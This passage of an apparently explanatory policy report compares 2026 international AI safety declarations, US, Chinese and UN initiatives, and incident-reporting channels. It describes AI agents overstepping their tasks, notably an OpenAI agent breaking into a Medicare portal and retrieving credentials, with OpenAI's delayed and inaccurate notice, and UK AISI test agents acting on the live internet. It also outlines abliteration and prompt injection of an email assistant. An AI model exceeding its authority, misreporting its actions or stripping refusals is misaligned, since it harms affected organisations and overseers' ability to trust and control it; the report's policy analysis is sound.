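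How the words "within their control" apply to the email assistant from earlier depends on where its model runs. If the assistant's maker uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the model. If the maker downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer can't. The signatories name one danger of open weights, abliteration, in which someone finds the pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with refusing a request and alters the weights to suppress it. The model then answers nearly anything. Developers acknowledge this risk and want to address it without losing the benefits of open models for research. Hugging Face, which runs a very popular site for sharing models, could label or remove such altered copies, but the text doesn't require it to.

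### What became weaker between September and November

The September text consisted of requests by politicians, most of them from countries without a leading AI company. In November, the companies themselves had to sign the wording. Asking someone else for mandatory testing is much easier than promising it, which probably explains most of the new qualifiers.

The commitment to independent testing weakened the most. The developers' promise in November leaves out "mandatory", "pre-deployment" and "sufficient access", and its two phrases containing "appropriate" largely leave the decision to each developer. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without a prior test by UK AISI. Under the Call for Control, this would have been acceptable if the American organisations that had access were qualified testers and could examine the model properly. Under the Paris Call, it would arguably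 have been acceptable even without any outside test, if Anthropic considered one inappropriate or inconsistent with its existing arrangements.

A government could still close this gap for companies under its authority. The general clause on compliance covers a model's whole lifecycle and requires "independent third-party evaluation", so a national standard that required tests before release would restore the September demand. Until a government sets such a standard, the weaker promise applies.

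The promise on incidents became weaker but broader between September and November. In September the leaders wanted governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. In November the signatories recognised "the value" of better arrangements and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, which commits them to little more than a discussion. However, their text mentions cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system and early signs of serious harm, and it covers exchanges between companies as well as between governments.

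The text signed in Paris drops both the proposed international institution and the idea that states should meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories instead point to existing bodies such as the Network. Using existing bodies is quicker than founding a new one, but only four of the Network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) signed in Paris.

The November signatories also promised less to countries without their own testers than the September leaders had requested. The leaders had asked governments to "ensure" that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but the signatories said only that networks can help make methods and results more accessible. A public repository would be of some use to a country such as Sierra Leone, which signed in Paris, but old test results can't show how a new model behaves in that country's languages.

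Several of the Paris promises have no counterpart in September: shutdown mechanisms, publication of findings, disclosure of known risks and channels for whistleblowers. Disclosure could help the small company that makes our email assistant. If a developer knows that its new model follows hidden instructions more often than the old one, it has promised to say so. But the promise doesn't specify whether developers will tell customers, the public or only a government. A developer that has tested a model badly will also know of few risks to disclose.

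### Who signed, and when

Both texts stayed open after their launch, and the lists of signatories changed within a day. This is why press reports disagree.

The Finnish president's office announced that 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined the Call for Control. They include European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Finland's president and prime minister. The other countries on the first list are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries besides the Commission. Either another country had joined overnight, or Stanciuc counted Finland twice because it had two signatories.

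France, the UK, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States and China were not among the first signatories of the Call for Control in September. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted on 23 September that the French minister for AI had not commented, and warned readers not to confuse a missing signature with opposition. The warning was sensible, since seven weeks later France signed and hosted a declaration that credits the Call as part of its groundwork.

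The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that endorsed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil society groups, among them LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to a note, the declaration is open to new endorsements and the list is being updated. On 10 November the Dutch government published a list with three more governments: Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK.

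| Text | Date of list | Where it appeared | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September | President of the Republic of Finland | 20 countries and the European Commission | None |
| Call for Control | 22 September | Stanciuc's press report | 21 countries and the European Commission | None |
| Paris Call | 9 November | Prime Minister of Canada | 6 | 10 |
| Paris Call | 10 November | Dutch government | 9 | 9 |

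The Dutch list of governments is later than the Canadian one, and the three additional countries on it probably joined after the Canadian list went online. The Dutch government dates every signature to 9 November, so they may have joined that same evening. Press reports that give the figures of six and ten, including one from the evening of 10 November, evidently relied on the Canadian list.

Both lists contain Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, appears only in the Canadian list, and this difference is harder to explain. The company may have withdrawn, or someone may have left it out by mistake when adding the new governments. The Dutch list also omits the four civil society groups, which suggests an editorial choice, since all four are unlikely to have changed their minds overnight.

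The Élysée and Dutch government versions also add "verification" to the list of areas in which the participants saw an urgent need for results. The Canadian version lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Verification is the most important item for anyone who wants to know whether the companies keep their word, but it appears only in the introduction, and none of the commitments that follow makes anyone responsible for it.

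Only five of the nine governments in Paris had been on the first list for the Call for Control: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Fifteen of the original 20 countries, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, don't appear on either Paris list, nor does the European Commission. The two texts therefore have rather different supporters, so the Paris text doesn't show that the whole September group settled for less.

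The companies are also a mixed group. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Some of the others do quite different work, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs, which is known for image generators. Most of the Paris promises are for "developers of frontier models", so it isn't clear how many of those promises these companies have made.

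### Speed against strictness

CeSIA, a French organisation that works on AI safety, said that the Paris Call is weak. Stanciuc points to its lack of shared risk limits. In September 2025, CeSIA helped launch an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things that AI systems must never do or be used for. The Paris Call contains no red lines, although it was one of the last chances to agree on them by that date.

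The organisers put speed and participation first. On the day, Macron wrote that AI was advancing very fast, that everyone had to act together, and that the participants had made commitments on independent evaluation, alerts and developers' responsibility. The signatories also cited the "urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results". A stricter text would have taken longer to negotiate, and some companies might have refused to sign it. An open text also lets hesitant governments join once they see who else has joined. The UK and Japan, which had stayed off the September list, were on the Paris list within a day.

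This is a good argument for leaving out a new institution or a common limit on hacking ability, since either could take years to agree. It's a weaker argument for leaving out dates, because the organisers could have named a host for the repository and a month for its first entries without settling any difficult question of science or law. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, yet companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted a nine-month deadline in them and promised to stop if they couldn't control a model's risks. The same companies promised less on both points in 2026, when their models were far better at breaking into computers.

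The signatories could still set deadlines and thresholds, which the text lacks, in the common framework they have promised but not yet written. The UK may have another opportunity, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the country's coming presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China.

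## Which powers stayed outside the Paris Call, and what do they do instead?

The United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI estimates the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves at most about 10% for the nine governments that signed, combined.

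The US government invites developers to let it test their models for hacking ability, and it leads a coalition that protects the AI supply chain. China is preparing safety standards and a law, and founding an international organisation. Both countries meet at the United Nations and in the G20, where the UK hopes to broker a wider agreement.

### Likely reasons for not signing

Why these powers stayed outside the Paris Call is largely a matter of inference, and the best evidence comes from an earlier summit in Paris. In February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the UK refused. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives reasons for both refusals. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on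 the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

The Paris Call of 2026 is mostly about evaluation, cyber attacks and control of AI systems, so some of the American objections no longer apply, but the dislike of multilateral commitments probably still does. In its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the White House complains that earlier governments tied American policy to international institutions, many of them driven by "a transnationalism that explicitly seeks to dissolve individual state sovereignty". A government with this view could easily object to the Paris wording on "independent oversight" of developers, since the signatories don't say who the overseer would be. It might also be reluctant to endorse strict compliance with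 standards that foreign authorities set for American companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the US government did not, so the government's position can't fully explain why Google and Meta stayed out. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Google is evidently willing to take part in international work on AI, as it also lets CAISI test its models and has an executive on the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of heads of state, UN officials and company leaders that first met in July 2026. The passage on removing safeguards from open-weight models could be awkward for Meta, which has released such models, but Mistral and Hugging Face accepted it.

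Another possible reason is a promise AI companies had made at home a few weeks earlier. After a White House meeting in September, leading AI and technology firms signed a "morally binding" accord to police their own development, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). A company that had just joined an accord its own government supported might have seen little to gain from a French one.

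China may have stayed out more because of the organisers than because of the text. In June, Macron described his plan as a platform for democracies, so France may have made little effort to persuade China to join. Chinese state media also object to small groups that set rules for everyone else, although China is building a group of its own.

### The American test of hacking ability

The American framework comes from Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It applies to "covered frontier models", which the government selects through a classified process. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Because the selection is secret, outsiders can't tell which models the government wanted to examine or whether a developer refused.

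The order doesn't directly mention testing. Tanner and colleagues found that the only purpose it gives for early access is to establish whether a model belongs in the covered group. The purpose became clearer in August, when the White House completed the framework by the order's deadline, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a set of cyber security assessments that measure what a model could do for an attacker.

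These are capability tests, so a model with poor hacking skills could pass easily and still obey instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, is only consulted, and in August it was unclear whether the new access would be used in CAISI's evaluations or kept separate from them. This matters to other countries because CAISI partners with UK AISI and belongs to the Network. If the results stay with the Treasury and the NSA, foreign testers will probably see them only when American officials decide to pass them on.

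A bad test result has no automatic legal consequence, because the order rules out any licence, permit or clearance before release. A White House official said in August that talks about the next steps had begun. The government can still pressure developers in other ways. In June it used export control rules to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. Neither measure penalises a company for declining a test, but a developer that wants federal contracts and foreign customers has good reason to agree to one.

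As a defensive measure, the order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate with industry and critical infrastructure operators in finding and fixing software flaws. Participation is again voluntary. The Treasury's leading role probably explains why its secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion in Paris rather than a technology official.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

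The main American project with other countries is Pax Silica, which the State Department coordinates to make the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs for AI more secure. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The declaration is non-binding. Ten more members joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, for which the Commission signed (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August, the think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories.

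At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said in an interview for IANS's *AI security* (2026) that he wanted people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology". By contrast, the signatories of the Call for Control wanted states to meet whenever a model crossed a capability threshold.

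Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting. They were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's contents based on the State Department's release, which calls the coming period the "Super Intelligence era".

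The signatories agree to identify and protect two kinds of assets. The first is **sensitive technology**, which covers anything, including goods, software, knowledge, components and manufacturing capacity, that would give a hostile government a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if it stole or bought it. The second is **critical infrastructure**, such as ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The danger is that someone disrupts these systems, gains control of them or sees the data that passes through them.

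They also call for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect these assets, and for less dependence on single suppliers. Five working groups are to turn this into practical cooperation:

- policies that support innovation
- adoption of AI in important sectors of the economy
- cooperation on the supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- security and resilience

None of the groups has testing AI models as its stated subject. The last one could take it up, but the two kinds of assets suggest a different priority. If someone stole the weights of a frontier model from a data centre and sold them abroad, the case would seem to fall squarely within the declaration, because the weights are software whose theft could give another state an advantage. The declaration would not help a user whose assistant was tricked by a stranger's email into hiding a message from them,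 because nothing was stolen or transferred.

Protection against theft has some value for the public because it keeps thieves from getting copies without safeguards. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) mentions misuse as well as unauthorised transfer among the things the initiative is meant to stop. But preventing theft can do very little about open-weight models, which anyone can download legally.

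The best-developed project under Pax Silica is a platform for checking shipments of chips and other sensitive goods, which the State Department wants to fund, starting in Panama. The platform would combine customs declarations, manifests and shipping records, verify shipments with cryptography and estimate their risk with AI. Inspectors could then concentrate on suspicious containers and let trusted companies through faster. This should make it harder to smuggle chips. The project also shows that the coalition's idea of AI security is very different from testing how a chatbot behaves.

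Funding and supervision are less certain. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), the State Department announced in March that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but public records don't show how much of this Congress has approved or the department has spent. The cargo platform could receive up to $50 million, although the official listing gave its total funding as $0. The ten governments also left open how they will carry out the declaration, a weakness it shares with the Paris Call.

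The declaration doesn't name China, but most readers will take its reference to economic coercion and illicit transfers of technology to mean China. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes the purpose as finding and protecting infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

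In August the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement to choose between the American coalition and China's rival framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). The United States has not forced a similar choice between Washington and Paris. Japan and the UK signed both November texts, and the Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica and signed the Paris Call. The Network's ten members are the governments with the most experience of joint testing. Six of them signed in San Francisco, although that meeting wasn't about testing, and four signed in Paris.

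### China's standards and its own organisation

China is working on both domestic rules and international institutions. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). If the standards require security tests, they could affect users far beyond China, because developers and companies in many countries build on Chinese open-weight models. But a foreign company that modifies a downloaded model would probably need to repeat the tests, and a Chinese standard would not require it to.

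CSIS reported in February 2025 that China had also set up a body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, though it worked somewhat differently from the British and American institutes. The body is not a member of the Network. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, started an international initiative on evaluating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. It asked organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. The Network does similar work, and if both efforts grow, there could be two sets of tests whose results are hard to compare.

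The larger project is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies later that year. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai, where it will probably have its headquarters. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. An action plan that the planning agency released at the same conference lists security governance as one of eight areas, along with computing and open ecosystems. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for governing AI.

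Chinese state media present China as the defender of a more inclusive approach. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) accuses the United States and its partners of forming an "exclusive small circle" and argues that AI governance "cannot be defined and limited by a few countries". This criticism of the declaration has some merit, since ten governments signed it and it affects trade with many others. But the Shanghai-based organisation's 29 founding members are also a minority of the world's states, and China will have more influence there than it would in an organisation run by the UN.

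The two powers had at least one recent opportunity to agree on AI security, when Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, four days after the San Francisco signing. The four goals in their joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), are to reform the UN, increase supplies of refined petroleum, limit the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, and hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI or create a channel for American and Chinese officials to discuss it, though they may do so elsewhere.

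### The United Nations and the G20

The UN is the only forum open to every government. In July 2026 all 193 member states met in Geneva with companies, researchers and civil society groups for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States took part at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue currently has no mandate to meet after that.

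The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which suggest that the UN would find it hard to concentrate on testing. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access to the technology) first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with few computers and no testing institute may care more about getting AI than about how American laboratories test it, so a universal agreement would probably have to offer such countries something besides security.

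The UN also has a 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel warned that clear evidence of a danger might come too late for governments to act on it. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared these would politicise the panel's work. The panel can therefore give governments a shared account of the risks but leaves others to propose rules.

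The UN Security Council took up AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the leaders published their Call for Control. The Council can impose obligations on every member state. But the United States and China, which had just declined to sign the voluntary Call, are permanent members, so either could veto a binding rule on testing.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The deadline is useful because neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call has one. But Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to it. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some experts had already called the UN's path unclear,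 partly because of the change of leadership.

The UK has the G20 in mind as the forum for the global agreement that Andy Burnham wants to broker. The G20, which the UK will chair in 2027, is much smaller than the UN but includes India, the EU and the African Union as well as the two powers. It cannot make law, and it works by consensus, so a single member can block or weaken a joint text. The UK is well placed to mediate with Washington and Paris because it signed both November texts and has one of the most experienced testing institutes, but its dependence on American companies for access to models makes it a less independent mediator.

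| Route | Who has joined | American and Chinese roles | What it does about testing AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Both governments are outside; three large American developers signed | Contains promises on independent evaluation and published findings |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten governments | The United States leads; China is outside | Protects technology and infrastructure; no working group named for model testing |
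| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | China leads | Mainly a platform for cooperation on innovation |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states can take part | Both are UN members | Discusses policy, with reports from a scientific panel |
| G20 in 2027 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both are members | The UK wants to broker a global agreement on AI |

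### A fast group or a complete one

Since 2023, small groups have produced more practical work than large ones. The Seoul statement of 2024 had only 11 signatories, yet it led to the Network and its three joint exercises. The Paris declaration of February 2025 had 61, and CSIS found few concrete actions in it. The French organisers had invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, which made agreement much harder. They secured promises of a public-interest platform and observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, but nothing comparable to a joint test.

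The United States belonged to the Seoul group and became the Network's first chair, so the members included the home government of most leading developers. The Paris group of November 2026 is equally small but lacks that government. It partly made up for this by getting the companies themselves to sign. In the Call's opening paragraphs, which the Dutch government published, the signatories acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

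A company's promise is less reliable if its government can overrule it. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI. If it did so again, both companies could comply without clearly breaking the Paris Call, because their promise to support independent evaluation leaves them so much discretion. The other signatories could complain, but the US government has made them no promises.

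China's absence makes it harder for foreign institutes to test Chinese models before release. They can test open-weight models without permission, but usually only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw a model that proves dangerously good at hacking. Earlier testing would require the cooperation of the developer and probably of the Chinese government.

Commitments can also put the members of a small group at a disadvantage. Independent tests take time, and a company that discloses its model's weaknesses gives competitors something to use in their advertising. The Paris Call is so flexible that Anthropic and OpenAI risk little by signing, even if Google and Meta do not. If the signatories replaced it with a compulsory test that delayed each of their releases by two months, they would have a reason to leave, because companies outside the group would gain an advantage. The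 group can therefore improve its methods on its own, but it can't make its rules much stricter unless the other large developers accept them too.

A universal agreement would remove this advantage, at least on paper, but it would take longer, and the version that both Washington and Beijing accepted might be very short. The Paris signatories can agree on a format for test results and publish findings on open-weight models without waiting for it. However, they need both powers to set a common threshold at which a model is too dangerous to release. Without them, the threshold would cover at most a tenth of the world's largest AI computing capacity and would not address most of the danger.

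For its G20 presidency, the UK could start with a commitment narrower than a global agreement, one that lets technical experts compare how they test models for hacking ability. It could resemble the two-sentence commitment to a dialogue on nuclear risks that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders made in Shenzhen. Neither side would have to open its laboratories or accept a foreign regulator, and the two governments would have a place to discuss AI security, which their November declaration did not provide.

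## How do countries warn each other of AI vulnerabilities and incidents?

Governments that can't agree on a common forum for AI security still have a practical reason to warn each other, because a flaw in widely used software exposes its users in every country. The channels for these warnings are older than language models and work best when someone finds a flaw in a known product and its maker can fix it. In 2026 AI strained these channels, partly because models found ordinary flaws much faster, and partly because AI agents attacked real computers that nobody had told them to attack.

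### From the finder to the user

The usual procedure for reporting a flaw is **coordinated vulnerability disclosure**. The finder tells the developer about the flaw privately, and the two agree on when to publish it. The developer releases a fix for users to install, with a warning about the flaw. Many finders set a time limit so that the developer can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days.

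National cyber agencies help when a flaw affects many products, when attackers are already using it, or when the finder can't reach the developer. If a Norwegian researcher finds a flaw in a Japanese mail server and gets no reply from its maker, Norway's national response team can ask its Japanese counterpart to find the right engineer. Both teams can then warn users in their own countries on the day the fix is released. The Five Eyes partners can also exchange secret details through their own channels.

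Developers and agencies refer to a flaw by its number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue to be sure they mean the same one. The American non-profit MITRE runs the catalogue with funding from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In April 2025 MITRE's contract came within a day of expiring. A month later the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own database.

Most of this sharing is voluntary, but from 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) requires manufacturers to report, within 24 hours of learning of it, any flaw that attackers are already using. The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, and the national team passes it on to other EU countries where the product is on sale. Because the duty covers only flaws in the manufacturer's own products, it doesn't apply to a developer whose AI agent breaks into someone else's website.

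### Which AI problems have a channel?

| Problem | Example | Existing channel | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in ordinary software | A mail server runs a stranger's commands | Private report to the developer, CVE number, national response teams | AI finds flaws faster than developers and users can deal with them |
| Flaw in an AI system | An email assistant obeys instructions hidden in a message | The developer's own reporting address; a CVE number if the flaw belongs to one product; Five Eyes channels for some sensitive findings | No common catalogue of weaknesses that many models share, and often no complete repair |
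| Harmful conduct by an AI agent | An agent breaks into a website while doing research | The response team in the victim's country, if anyone tells it | No agreed recipient, deadline or form of report |

The older channels for reporting software vulnerabilities can handle some AI flaws. In June 2025 Microsoft assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Labs had found in its Copilot assistant. A hostile email could make the assistant reveal its user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

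A jailbreak that works on ten models from six developers is harder to report than a flaw in a single product. The finder has to contact each developer separately, and the catalogue has no obvious entry for a weakness shared across products. Developers may block the exact wording but miss close variants, and they can't update open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

Existing warning channels are least suited to harmful conduct by AI agents. Incident response teams normally expect an attacker with a motive and a victim who notices something. When an agent goes beyond its task, the victim may notice nothing, and the best evidence is in the developer's logs, often in another country. Even if the developer fixes the agent, the victim still has to find out what the agent read or changed.

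### Reporting schemes for AI incidents

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that coordinates economic policy, has done the most to give countries a common vocabulary. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard".

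A scheme that collects only incidents would leave out near misses. If an AI agent tries to plant malicious code and fails, for example, the attempt counts only as a hazard under these definitions, yet governments could learn nearly as much from it as from a successful one.

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), the OECD proposed 29 items of information for incident reports, seven of them mandatory, so that reports from different countries would be comparable. Officials could use these reports to see, for example, whether the same model keeps causing the same harm. But the framework is voluntary, and it is better suited to recording incidents than to issuing urgent warnings, because it sets no deadline and doesn't specify which foreign government a developer should contact. The OECD also runs a public incident monitor, but it relies on news reports, so it misses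 incidents that only the developer knows about.

Some laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but they can leave affected foreign countries without a warning. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent only copied files from a foreign government's website, the incident would normally fall outside the definition, and any report would go to California rather than to the affected country.

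### The Medicare portal: 83 days without a warning

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of the public versions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a summary of press reports, supplies some of the later dates.

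| Date in Australia | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach during a review of old training and test runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public | Still only OpenAI, because nobody had read the email |
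| 11 September | The agency's cyber team found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | Services Australia |
| 15 September | The team confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate | The national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | The news went beyond the technical agencies | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
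| 22 September | Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details | No one new |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | The public |

The email came 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

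OpenAI's notice was still inaccurate after the extra weeks. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI later said publicly that the model did retrieve credentials. Services Australia would have been better off with a rough warning in August, when it could have started replacing the credentials.

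The email also went to the wrong channel. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", so the email arrived where a member of the public might report a weak password page. That was a reasonable way to report the website flaw, but a poor way to tell a government that a foreign company's AI agent had used the flaw to get into government systems.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, published by the prime minister's department, found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that Australian procedures worked well for malicious attacks but could not identify a novel incident of this kind. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the technical repair.

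Some observers doubted that the incident was a hack. The news site The Record studied archived versions of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had enabled guest access, so the agent might have done only what the site allowed. But Services Australia's testers confirmed a vulnerability, and OpenAI later wrote that its model had run commands on the server. The agent's logs would help settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them by early October.

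An alert system could not have helped during the first 54 days, because nobody had noticed the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. If an alert system had required notification within 72 hours from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A staffed contact point at the national cyber agency could also have cut much of the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

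The rapid alerts mentioned in the Paris Call would not have guaranteed either improvement, because the signatories set no deadline and Australia has not signed. OpenAI has signed, but a company could still finish its investigation before sharing information and argue that the information was "timely".

The delay also affected other countries. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents had done things their users didn't intend. Because OpenAI emailed the organisations separately, each learned only part of what had happened. A shared alert would have let governments see much sooner that the same company's agents were getting into systems in several countries.

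### Australia's plan for compulsory reports

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose large fines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that developers will have to alert the government quickly to serious incidents. The government plans to introduce the necessary law in parliament in 2027. The recommendation is more cautious than the announcement, because PM&C only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reports with a deadline. These would cover misaligned behaviour by AI systems as well as cyber incidents.

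Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes another recommendation, which would protect developers who report incidents and near misses. The protection would be modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government may use what a company tells its cyber agency. A further recommendation, in tension with this one, is that officials consider a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

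A company that fears prosecution will consult its lawyers before it reports an incident to the government, which will delay the report. But a company that can escape every penalty by reporting has less reason to prevent the next incident. The law could protect the report itself while letting prosecutors use evidence they obtain elsewhere. It could also punish late reporting separately, so that a company is always worse off staying silent than reporting.

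OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome compulsory reporting of incidents. They have good reason to, since they already notify victims voluntarily and a common duty would also apply to competitors that don't. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose and respond to incidents. Australia should accept the technical help, but it would be unwise to let OpenAI set the reporting deadline, since the company's own email was late.

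### The UK AISI test: three days, then a same-day warning

UK AISI, a government body, caused the incident in July while measuring how well several models could hack. The models had open internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. UK AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* that its agents then began to act against real people.

- **21 July:** The first of several disclosures by AI companies appears, describing agents that exceeded their authority during cyber tests.
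- **25 July:** Agents under test at UK AISI start unsanctioned activity on the live internet. It continues for three days.
- **28 July:** UK AISI's security team notices unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contains the incident within about an hour. Later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute cuts off all access to the models and briefs the NCSC and other authorities.
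- **By 4 August:** UK AISI discloses the incident publicly.

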